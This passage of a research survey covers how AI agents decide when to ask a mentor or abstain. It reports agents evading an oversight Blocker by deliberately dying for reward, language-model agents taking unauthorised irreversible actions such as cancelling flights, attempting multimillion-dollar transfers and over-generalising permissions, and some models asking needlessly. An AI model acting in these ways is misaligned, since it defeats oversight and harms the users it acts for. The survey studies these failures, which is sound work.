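The second theorem shows that caution isn't always enough. Suppose every situation is at distance T, and committing is equally likely to always earn 1 or always earn 1 − L × T. Let L be 1 and T be 1,000. If the agent ever commits, it loses 999 points in the bad case, an average of 499.5 over the two cases. If it never commits, it misses 1,000 points in the good case, an average of 500. Either way, its expected regret is at least 499.5 in one of the two cases, and this minimum grows in proportion to T, as in the Heaven or Hell problem. An agent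 that always abstains stays safe but can't find out whether committing would have been worthwhile.

### Exploring inside a trusted region

Between these extremes, an agent can explore where its mistakes are tolerable. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm sets a trusted region of radius ln(T) around the familiar point, and the agent always abstains outside it. The algorithm divides the region into cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)). In each cube, the agent commits until its results there show that the average reward is almost certainly negative, after allowing for noise and for differences within the cube, and from then on it abstains there.

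If the agent takes a million steps and each situation is described by one number, the region runs from about −13.8 to 13.8 and contains about 2,800 intervals, each 0.01 wide. If L is 1, no commitment in the region loses more than about 14 points. The agent makes mistakes in order to learn, but each is small compared with what it can earn in a million steps.

If situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of order

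(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T).

Here σ² measures the noise in the rewards, and the last factor is the probability that a situation falls outside the trusted region. The first part is the reward lost while learning inside the region, and the second is the reward the agent misses by abstaining outside it. Both are sublinear, but the logarithms make the first part large in short runs. In one dimension, if L + σ² equals 1 and other constants are ignored, the first part is smaller than T only for runs of more than about 24 million steps. In shorter runs, the bound is no better than the bound for an agent that always abstains. As with the mentor-based algorithms, the bound becomes much weaker when more numbers describe a situation.

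Liaw and Plaut simulated the algorithm in one dimension for up to 500,000 steps. They drew situations either from a normal distribution, where very distant ones are extremely rare, or from a Cauchy distribution, where they are fairly common. In some simulations committing always earned 1, and in others it earned 1 minus the distance. A standard algorithm that ignores unfamiliarity did well in three of the four combinations but failed badly in the fourth, where distant situations were common and dangerous. The cautious algorithm did well in all four. The reward function and the inputs satisfied the theory's assumptions exactly, so the simulations illustrate it in favourable conditions.

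### What abstaining can replace

An agent that can abstain doesn't need a mentor to be available. Liaw and Plaut argue that this matters because giving every AI system a human supervisor may become impractical. Their agent also learns from the rewards it observes, so it doesn't inherit a mentor's mistakes.

In exchange, it needs an option that is safe in every situation. A surgical robot can decline to begin an operation, but it can't safely stop halfway through one with an artery open. A self-driving car on a motorway has the same problem. A mentor can help in such cases because they can choose any action, including one the agent would never have considered.

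The agent also learns nothing by abstaining. A robot that asks a surgeon about an unfamiliar situation can use the answer the next time something similar happens, whereas one that abstains will have to abstain every time the situation recurs. The agent can learn only within the trusted region, whose size depends on the length of the run and not on what the agent has learned. Liaw and Plaut suggest that future versions could expand the region around cubes where committing has proved safe.

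Other algorithms with a safe fallback are less cautious. They assume that each step can do only limited harm and that the fallback meets the safety requirements by a known margin, which lets them explore aggressively some of the time. Liaw and Plaut make neither assumption, but their algorithm has to be given L and the amount of noise, and its guarantee doesn't cover situations whose distribution changes over time.

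Liaw and Plaut's model captures irreparable harm only for a run of fixed length. A loss of a million points ruins a run of a million steps, because the agent can earn at most one point per step. Over a trillion steps, the same loss averages a millionth of a point per step. They acknowledge this and suggest modeling irreparable harm with traps, which an agent can't recover from however long the run. They also note that an agent may need to act safely on its own until help arrives. A robot that could do this might hold still, where that is safe, until the surgeon is free to answer.

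## Experiments with simulated agents and robots

Most of the proofs assume the agent can recognise danger or novelty, for example because it has a reliable measure of how far apart two situations are or a list that contains the mentor's true policy. Experimenters have to replace this assumption with a program that works on camera images or joint angles. The program usually computes a score on each time step, such as the agent's confidence in its next action, and the agent queries the mentor when the score crosses a threshold. The score and threshold together form a trigger, which researchers can test by counting both queries and failures.

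### A person who watches every frame

An agent doesn't need to decide when to ask for help if a mentor watches everything it does. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn three Atari video games, which were slowed down for the purpose. Whenever the agent was about to cause an outcome the researchers had defined as catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions, called the Blocker, took over for another 12 to 24 hours. The query rate was in effect 100% while the person was watching and zero after the Blocker took over.

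The catastrophe in Pong was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

Penalties without blocking did not make the agents safe. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of making a forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and 30%. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. An agent that avoids an error stops receiving the penalty for it, and with further training it gradually forgets to avoid the error.

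Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, but an agent that dies at the right moment gets to repeat that level, where it scores more than on the second. An early Blocker kept the death rate low for most of the first 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. The Blocker's 20,000 training frames probably included nothing like this position.

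The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training labels and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames. Without oversight, the rate was 0.005. An agent that seeks reward will find the harmful actions that the Blocker misses whenever they increase its reward. Plaut and colleagues' agent avoids this problem by ignoring reward.

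Saunders and colleagues also estimated the human labour as

time per frame × frames per catastrophic frame × catastrophic frames needed.

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per frame and one frame in 166 was catastrophic, so collecting the 120 catastrophic examples the Blocker needed comes to about 4.4 hours. An agent that has already learned to avoid the forbidden zone attempts to enter it only about once in 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 such examples from it would take 110 days. The estimate for Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames just to reach all the dangerous ledges, was at least a year.

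As the agent becomes safer, a person has to watch longer for each useful example. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggested calling the person only when the agent is near danger or in an unfamiliar situation. They added that the rule for calling must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

### Asking when the robot expects to differ from its mentor

Robotics researchers had already begun to build such rules into imitation learners. Many of these learners are based on DAgger, a 2011 method in which the learner acts, the mentor labels every situation the learner reaches with the right action, and the learner trains on all the labels collected so far. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, a version that needs fewer labels. A second network uses the camera image to predict whether the learner's steering would differ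 from the mentor's by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the network predicts a larger difference, the mentor drives.

They tested the trigger in a car racing simulator, where the mentor was a program that could see the exact positions and speeds of all cars. A car trained only to copy recorded driving did poorly alone. With the trigger, it drove perfectly, and the mentor was in control 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of further training on the situations the trigger had picked out, the car also drove perfectly alone. A perfect score meant completing three laps on each of three test tracks, so the car drove at most nine laps in each condition.

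The size of an agent's difference from its mentor is not a reliable measure of danger. A robot arm moving through open air can safely stray far from its mentor's path, but one about to grasp an object can't. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) therefore adds a measure called doubt, which is how much the actions chosen by several networks trained on the same examples differ. These actions tend to be similar near the examples and to differ more further away, so doubt is a rough substitute for the distance rule in the safety proofs.

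One test used a simulated pendulum that the agent had to balance upright. It compared a trigger based on the agent's doubt with one based on the difference between the agent's action and the mentor's, which requires the mentor's answer on every step. In 30 repetitions of six training rounds, the agent never failed with the doubt trigger, but it sometimes failed with the difference trigger at both thresholds tested. These failures happened because the agent sometimes matched the mentor by chance in situations it knew nothing about, many of them dangerous, and the difference trigger then let it act.

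The doubt trigger also let the agent act in a much smaller range of states, which could explain part of its advantage. But when Menda and colleagues gave both triggers ranges of equal size, the doubt trigger still kept the agent close to states it had learned about, and no run entered a dangerous state. They warn that the method treats familiar states as safe. In some tasks, even an expert must repeatedly pass close to danger, so the agent becomes familiar with dangerous states too.

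### Counting interruptions as well as answers

The query rate doesn't measure everything a mentor has to do. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the mentor's burden as

L × C + D,

where C is the number of times control passes between robot and mentor, L is the time each switch takes, and D is the number of actions the mentor performs. Suppose a switch takes as long as ten actions. A mentor who takes over ten times for two actions each spends 220 units of time, because each intervention involves two switches. A mentor who takes over twice for ten actions each spends 60. The query rate is the same in both cases.

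LazyDAgger asks for help when SafeDAgger would, but the robot takes back control only once its own proposals are very close to the mentor's actions. On three simulated walking and running tasks, it switched control 60% less often than SafeDAgger and used 88% fewer mentor actions than DAgger. On a simulated fabric-smoothing task, it switched less often than SafeDAgger but used more mentor actions, so it is better there only if switching takes long enough to outweigh the extra mentor actions.

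The same group then added an estimate of risk. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks for help when its networks disagree or when it predicts a low chance of completing the task. The second condition covers familiar but delicate moments, such as moving a fork close to a person's mouth. The operator sets a budget, for example 1% of time steps, and the algorithm sets the thresholds for disagreement and risk so that 1% of the states visited so far exceed each one. Between 1% and 2% of those states therefore meet at least one condition.

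With help available, the robot succeeded in every test, both at inserting a peg in simulation and at routing a cable with a physical arm. In another study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while also doing a concentration task. Compared with the next best algorithm, the robots did 80% better and the people did 58% better at their own task.

The budget limits how many questions the robot asks, but not the risk it takes. If 5% of the visited states were dangerous, thresholds set for a 1% budget would leave the robot to handle most of them without help. The robot also learns to estimate risk partly from its own unsupervised attempts, which is reasonable when failure means dropping a peg but not when it could mean severing an artery.

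### An agent that learned to run right

In these robot experiments, the agent had the right goal but sometimes lacked the skill to achieve it. An agent can also pursue the wrong goal skillfully. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

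Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help could fix this. They trained one agent with the coin at the right and a mentor agent with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever its trigger for asking for help fired, it took the mentor's action for one step. The agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing otherwise, and it did not learn from the mentor's help.

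Five of the triggers measured confidence. The network produces a raw score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. Depending on the trigger, the agent asked for help when its highest probability was low, when its highest raw score was low, when the probability or raw score of its chosen action was low, or when the probabilities were spread over many actions. All five helped, even when the agent rarely asked, and they did about equally well.

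Two more triggers used Deep SVDD, a method for detecting novelty. It trains a network to map familiar observations into as small a sphere as possible, then scores each new observation by its distance from the centre. Trinh and colleagues applied it to the image on the screen in one trigger and, in the other, to the agent's internal representation of that image, the list of numbers from which the agent computes its action scores. The image version did only slightly better than the confidence triggers, perhaps because the coin takes up very few pixels.

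They also tried asking at random, with the same probability on every step, and trained two "skylines" that show how much better a trigger could be. A skyline is a network that learns when to ask by practising on the changed levels with the mentor, which real applications would rarely allow. These were the results at equal query rates:

| Trigger | Where the agent asked | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Mostly at the far right wall | Better than never asking |
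| Random | Evenly through the level | Clearly better than confidence |
| Novelty of the internal representation | Throughout the level, without regard to the coin | About the same as random |
| Skyline using the internal representation | Mainly near ledges | Far better than random |
| Skyline using the image | Only when the coin was in view | Far better than random |

### Why the agent asked too late

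In training, running right always earned the same reward as reaching the coin, so the agent could choose every action without noticing the coin. When the coin appears halfway through a level, the agent still sees familiar ground, ledges and monsters and keeps running as confidently as before. It becomes uncertain only after it has missed the coin and reached the far wall, where the level does not end as every training level did.

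The query rates support this explanation. Trinh and colleagues set each confidence threshold from the training levels, for example at a value that would have made the agent ask on 20% of its steps there. If the moved coins had lowered the agent's confidence overall, the same threshold would have caused more queries on the changed levels. But the agent still asked on very nearly 20% of its steps.

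The skylines' results suggest that the internal representation leaves out the coin. The skyline that saw the image asked for help on 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never when it was out of view. The skyline that saw only the internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% of steps without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay in its practice levels, so that the mentor could guide the agent's jump.

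A trigger that uses this representation treats a ledge with a coin and a ledge without one as almost the same situation, although the mentor would act differently on them. This breaks the assumption of local generalization. Copying the mentor's action from one ledge can lose the coin on the other, however small the distance between them. Adjusting the threshold can't help, because the distance doesn't capture whether a coin is present. A trigger that uses the image can take the coin into account, but a general measure of novelty gives it little weight.

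Random queries do well because they don't depend on what the agent detects. An agent that asks at random on 20% of steps has an 89% chance of asking at least once during ten steps near the coin. A confidence trigger with the same query rate may use nearly all its queries at the wall. A single answer may not be enough for the agent to collect the coin, but a few early corrections can put it on the right path.

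An alternative is to change the training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that agents ran past the coin less often when more of their training levels had randomly placed coins. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) deals with cases where levels that separate the true goal from its substitute are very rare in training but common in use. Minimax regret means choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across all levels, so a rare level can matter as much as a common one. The method works only if the training includes levels that separate the two goals or can generate them.

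### Nineteen environments and 23 methods

CoinRun is a single game with an unusual trap for the agent, but *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments. Three are small grid worlds, 11 are video games and five are tasks for a simulated robot arm. In each, the agent masters an easier or more limited version of the task, then faces a changed version with a mentor available. The journal version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), calls this problem YRC-0. YRC stands for yielding and requesting control, and the zero means that the agent has no contact with the mentor during training.

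The score subtracts a penalty for every step the mentor controls. If the mentor earns 10 points in 50 steps, it averages 0.2 points per step. At a penalty level of 0.5, each step under the mentor loses half of that, or 0.1 points. At level 1, each step loses the full 0.2 points, so always using the mentor earns about zero. The researchers repeat the test at several penalty levels between 0 and 1 and combine the results into one number.

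No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a suitable probability, beat more sophisticated triggers in several environments. Confidence triggers did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten, although in the CoinRun study Deep SVDD had matched or beaten them. A trigger's success in one environment is therefore weak evidence of how it will do in another.

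To choose a threshold without access to the mentor, Danesh and colleagues simulated the later situation by having the trained agent play the mentor and a deliberately undertrained copy play the agent. This worked well, and choosing thresholds under the real test conditions instead brought little improvement in most environments. Replacing the trigger with a network trained on the changed tasks brought a large improvement in ten of the 19 environments. The main weakness was therefore in what the triggers could express, and better tuning would not have removed it.

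The gap was largest for the robot arm. On the task of packing pairs of objects into boxes, even the worst practised network scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the best ordinary trigger. On the other four arm tasks, the difference was at least 21% to 40%, depending on the task. In 15 of the 19 environments, practised networks did better when given the raw observation than when given only the agent's internal representation or action probabilities. The CoinRun agent's failure to represent the coin thus seems to be one example of a common problem, which is that training an agent to act alone does not give it the information it needs to know when to ask for help.

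Some ordinary triggers came close to the best possible score in environments where the agent was uncertain about the thing that could go wrong. In one grid world, the agent has to cross a field of lava through a gap, and touching the lava is fatal. The agent was confident on open ground and uncertain at the edges, so triggers based on confidence and novelty both worked well. In another, it has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a larger grid than it had trained on. Low confidence was again a good sign that it was about to make a mistake.

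### Newer triggers

Several projects since 2025 try to replace fixed thresholds on uncertainty. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) argues that a fixed threshold can't keep up with a robot whose policy changes as it learns. Its robot instead learns from cases where a person watched and stepped in, and asks for help when it predicts that the person would step in. The robot regains control when its proposed action is close enough to the person's. The method was developed partly in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with safety tasks. It reduces the need for someone to watch constantly later on, but a person still has to watch at first, as in the Atari experiments.

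*Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a general-purpose model, separate from the robot's own policy, to estimate how far the task has progressed. The robot calls a person when these estimates, compared over a short and a longer period, indicate that it is in trouble. Neither the model nor the rule for calling needs retraining as the robot learns. In simulation, the robot's success without help rose over three rounds of learning, and the method gained more per unit of human effort than the alternatives.

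An outside model might not share the robot's blind spots. In CoinRun, a model that understood the task could detect that the coin was now behind the agent. But lost progress reveals an error only after it has happened. Detecting the error then is soon enough if the robot has dropped a screw, but too late if it has cut an artery.

A novelty detector also worked poorly as a direct safety signal in one experiment from *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026). The experiment used random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the output of a second, fixed network, and large prediction errors mark unfamiliar inputs. The agent learned to drive in a simulated racing environment with a limit on total safety violations, and the novelty score could increase the pressure to stay within that limit. The score stayed small throughout training, so it had little effect, and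 every run ended above the limit. The researchers did not measure whether novelty rose at dangerous moments, so the experiment doesn't show why the signal failed. It also didn't involve the agent asking for help.

*Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) places the difficulty in adapting to a change rather than detecting it. Its controller works from images, sorts each unfamiliar state into a known type of change, and adds a correction trained for that type. The safety proofs require the agent to recognise types of change that nobody has listed, which is a different task from recognising those the designers have prepared for.

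*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, notes that thresholds control how often a robot asks for help, so the result depends on how accurate the underlying estimates are. The models in Pathak and Krishna's robot repair study lacked accurate estimates.

### Restarts, scripted mentors and rare failures

None of these experiments tests the algorithms from the proofs. Cohen and colleagues' simulated travel agency comes closest, but they deliberately included the mentor's policy in the agent's list of policies. Menda and colleagues' five or ten networks resemble the imitator's list of plausible policies, but nothing guarantees that any of them is right.

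Most of the agents also learned their skills by failing. An agent that dies in CoinRun starts a new level, so it could die many times in training before anyone tested whether it asked for help. The results therefore apply to a competent agent that moves to a changed environment, and provide little evidence about an agent that must avoid catastrophe from its first step. Saunders and colleagues protected their agent from the start, but only from catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. By the time a person sees the surgical robot close the wrong vessel, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

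The mentors were mostly programs that answered immediately and did not tire. Zhang and Cho's mentor could see the positions of cars that the learner had to infer from a camera image, whereas the proofs require both to have the same information. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that simulated mentors may not reflect people's variability and biases, and that the penalty for a query may change over time. Their scoring also counts the harm from any failure as no greater than the loss of one episode's reward.

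Even a flawless record in these experiments would not rule out a substantial risk. If a system completes *n* independent runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its risk of failure per run is below about 3/*n*. The pendulum's 180 runs without a failure are compatible with a risk of 1.7% per run. A thousand flawless levels of CoinRun would be compatible with a risk of 0.3% per level, at which an agent would have only a 5% chance of completing another thousand without a failure. Showing that the risk is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure, all under the conditions the agent will later face.

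Simulators can supply millions of runs, but only of situations their designers thought to include. Physical robots are slower, and researchers can't let them cause serious harm just to measure how often it happens. *CRAFT* (2026) describes a system in which a robot asks for help when its uncertainty falls within a set band. In one of the paper's studies, some errors did more harm than others, but that study failed its own validity check, and the paper makes no claim about safety.

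## Experiments on when language-model agents ask

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions, such as searching records, editing files or sending money. Its designers don't have to build a separate trigger for asking, because the model can write to its user at any point. The user serves as the mentor, and the model decides when a question is worth asking.

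An agent can have two different reasons to ask. It may lack a fact about what the user wants, such as which of two files with the same name they mean. Or it may know which file they mean but still need to check whether it may delete it permanently. In the proofs, one query settles both doubts because the mentor answers with an action. A user usually answers only the question the agent asks, so an agent that is good at finding missing facts can still delete things without permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates the two kinds of question, but most studies measure only one or count both as the same.

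### What a missing fact is worth

Tang, Fan and colleagues (November 2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measure only questions about missing facts. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. The agent receives a short request and a set of incomplete or outdated records. The mentor, called the operator, knows what the records leave out, such as that one vehicle must be back by 10:00. The mentor can send at most 15 messages and answers only questions about a specific object, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing.

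A plan's loss is 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best possible one, up to a maximum of 1. An agent that hasn't asked about a fact *h* doesn't know whether the records are right or *h* has changed the problem, but it must commit to one plan for both cases. Tang and colleagues value the fact by the regret of not knowing it:

regret of *h* = min over plans *x* of max(loss of *x* if the records are right, loss of *x* if *h* holds).

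Regret here is the worst-case loss of the safest plan, compared with the best possible plan. In the proofs, regret compares the agent with a mentor instead. If the same plan is best in both cases, the regret is zero and the answer can't improve the decision.

In one task, the agent plans a blend of sweets, and the records contain the wrong prices for maltose and glucose syrup. At the true prices, the best possible profit is $2,800. Suppose the agent knows every fact except one of these prices:

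| Unknown price | Best profit according to the records | Apparent loss | Does the best blend change? | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose syrup | $3,250 | $450 | No | 0 |
| Maltose | $5,110 | $2,310 | Yes | 0.093 |

The true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit by $450, but the agent would make the same blend at either price, so asking can't recover any of that money. The maltose price does change the best blend. If the agent doesn't know it, the safest blend earns at most 9.3% less than the best profit, a shortfall of about $260 if the true price applies and $475 if the recorded price does. Asking about maltose is therefore worthwhile, but it is worth much less than the apparent loss of $2,310, because most of that money is lost whatever the agent makes.

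The value of a question also depends on what the agent already knows. In a task with shared rides, the regret for one vehicle's deadline is 0.353 when the agent knows only the records, but 0.007 when it knows all the other facts. The regret for a 25-minute limit on rides instead rises from 0 to 0.141.

### Four models that asked about the wrong things

To find out whether agents ask about what matters, Tang and colleagues give some facts a twin. This is a similar fact about another object that sounds equally important but leaves the best plan unchanged. They tested four models on all 43 tasks, and also gave each model every fact in advance for comparison. These are the results for the first plan each agent submitted:

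| Model | Questions per task | Loss with all facts given | Loss when it had to ask | Plans nobody could carry out | Useful facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

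The models planned far better when they had all the facts, so most of the loss came from failing to learn those facts. Asking more questions didn't solve this. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins.

The agent could revise a plan up to twice if the mentor rejected it, and these revisions reduced the average loss to between 0.42 and 0.62. GLM-5.3 Flash had asked the mentor almost nothing, but its loss still fell from 0.98 to 0.62 because it learned from the rejections that something was wrong. An agent that has already sent the money can't benefit from a rejection, so the loss on the first plan better indicates how an agent would handle irreversible decisions.

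Real people were less forthcoming than the usual simulated users. When 19 people played the mentor in 79 sessions, 43% of their replies after a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary language model in the same role. Tang and colleagues therefore built a simulated mentor that withholds the fact about as often as people do, and used it for the main results. Their ban on general questions may make the tasks harder than real work, where a dispatcher might answer "anything unusual today?" with a complete list.

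### Pausing before a step that cannot be undone

Sometimes a missing fact makes an irreversible action unsafe, so the two reasons to ask overlap. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested this with requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", where two people of that name may have reservations. They used 16 kinds of request, each involving a final action, and varied what the agent's search tool showed. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent took the action:

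| What the search showed | 36 earlier models | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96% to 100% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93% to 100% |
| One of two records, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

When the tool counted the second record, the newest models always looked it up and then never acted. When the tool didn't count it, they acted almost as if there were only one record. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the agent can't read anything that distinguishes the two cases, it must act before its first question equally often in both. As in Heaven or Hell, the agent can't get the information on its own. To be safe when there are two reservations, it would have to ask every time, even when there is only one.

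They also gave customers in a simulated shop a namesake with the same postcode. When the search returned the namesake first, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest did so in about a fifth. A search tool that required the customer's street before showing any account eliminated these errors. When the customer knew the street and told the truth, agents completed 66.5% of tasks with this tool, compared with 66.0% when there was no namesake.

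In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair contains a task the agent should complete and a nearly identical one it should not, for example because a requirement is missing or the stakes are too high. Refusing and asking a question both count as correct restraint, so the score combines cases where the agent lacks facts with cases where it lacks permission. On average, the models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should complete, but only 59% of those they should not. On pairs with high-stakes actions, the best model got both tasks right in 53% of pairs and the worst in 7%.

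Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and failed only because the simulated account didn't contain enough money. The models were also no more restrained on tasks that would change something than on tasks that only required a report.

Models tend to look more careful when they judge an action than when they carry it out. Pochampally gave ten models 48 scenarios, each in one version to judge and another to act on. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask the user in 47.5% of its judgements, but in only 4.2% of runs where it had to do the task itself. The other nine models also asked less often when acting. The two versions differed in several ways, including whether the instructions mentioned permission, so the experiment doesn't identify the cause. *SEAM* (2026), which studied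 agents that operate websites, offers a possible reason. When asked about harmful tasks, the agents said to stop in 29% to 45% of cases if the decisive fact was on the current page, but in only 2% to 14% if they had read it several screens earlier.

These tests cover models of different ages, and newer models seem to show more restraint. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data.

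### When "no need to ask" spreads

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user tells an agent to stop asking for confirmation during a small coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agent then began a new session with its own note from the chore and received a high-stakes request. Looking at its surroundings would have revealed a reason to check with the user. A separate model rated the stakes at a median of 2 out of 10 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks.

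Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without checking in fewer than 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet did so in about 80% and Opus in 49% to 58%, depending on whether the task involved coding or everyday life. In one case, an agent sent $1.2 million in payments to an unverified account. Errors in the notes were part of the cause, since 93% of those examined stated a broader permission than the user had given. But a full transcript of the original conversation also raised the rate of unsafe actions, to between 10% and 60% depending on the set of tasks.

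The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues reuses an answer only in situations close to the one where the mentor gave it. These agents did not check for closeness, and applied permission for a trivial deletion to a million-dollar payment. They had also learned a general rule about when to ask, which the mentor in the proofs never teaches.

### Too few questions and too many

An agent can get the number of questions wrong in both directions at once. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed three to five essential facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only relevant questions. On the database tasks, a model counted as successful if it solved the task in any of three attempts:

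| Model | Solved with all facts given | Solved when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about | Share of its questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

GPT-5.3-Codex mostly guessed. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more of the missing facts, but nearly two thirds of its questions were useless. No model solved more than 10% of the programming tasks when it had to ask.

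Other studies of missing facts found the same combination. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), only two models asked a question in more than 5% of information tasks. The models asked 609 questions in total, of which 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already said. *LHAW* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the trials where it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%.

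Models also sometimes act without permission when they should ask, and ask when they don't need to. Pochampally compared ten models with the majority view of three computer science students. Depending on the model, the models acted in 20% to 59% of cases where the students would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of cases where the students would have acted. After finding "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in GPT-5.1 Thinking, OpenAI listed it among the deceptive behaviours it tests for.

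### Confidence as a trigger

A natural remedy is to have the agent ask when its confidence is low. This works only if the agent tends to be less confident in the cases it will get wrong than in those it will get right. Calibration, the usual measure, doesn't guarantee that. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a constant estimate can be perfectly calibrated. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and always reports 80% confidence is calibrated, but its reports don't help it decide when to ask.

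In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) studied agents that can hand a whole decision to a person, which is close to a query in the proofs. Eight models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then chose whether to act on the prediction or ask. If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right, by the same reasoning as the ask-or-act threshold for robots. When the models were told how accurate a prediction was, GPT-5-mini acted more often than not once accuracy reached about 53%, while Llama 3.3 70B usually asked even at nearly 100%.

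Without that information, the models had to rely on their own estimates of their accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred these estimates from how often the models asked for help, and found them too high in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions its estimate ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 too high.

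An agent's confidence predicts success better at the end of a task than in the middle. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models report their confidence at every step of long web searches and other research tasks. They measured the chance that a successful attempt had higher confidence than a failed one, which would be 50% by guessing. On average this chance was 85% after the last step, but at most about 60% halfway through, and still below 70% when the attempt was nine tenths complete. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their earlier confidence was about a search they didn't finish.

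Confidence measured late in a task is good enough for deciding whether to repeat a search, but it comes too late to stop the agent from deleting files halfway through. However, the study tested whether confidence predicts the result of a whole task, and a signal that fails at this might be better at predicting whether the next action is dangerous.

Training can improve the early signal somewhat. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded agents in text-based environments for confidence that matched their eventual results. The agents learned to recognise earlier which tasks they would fail, and their success rate did not drop. But they did not learn to predict which of several attempts at the same task would fail, and an agent needs to predict this to ask for help only when an attempt is going wrong.

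### Changing when agents ask

Zhao and colleagues tested the simplest change, an added instruction telling agents to do only what the user's words authorised. With this instruction, when the search tool counted a second record, the earlier models acted in 9% of runs, down from 54%. But most of them also became at least 20 percentage points less likely to act when there was only one record and they should have gone ahead. If the tool gave no sign of a second record, the instruction made agents more cautious in general without helping them tell the two cases apart.

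Models do better with precise rules. Pochampally gave three models written policies that determined when to ask, and the models were 97% to 100% accurate. All six errors were unnecessary questions. The difficulty seems to lie in cases that nobody has written a rule for, which are also where the proofs rely most on a mentor.

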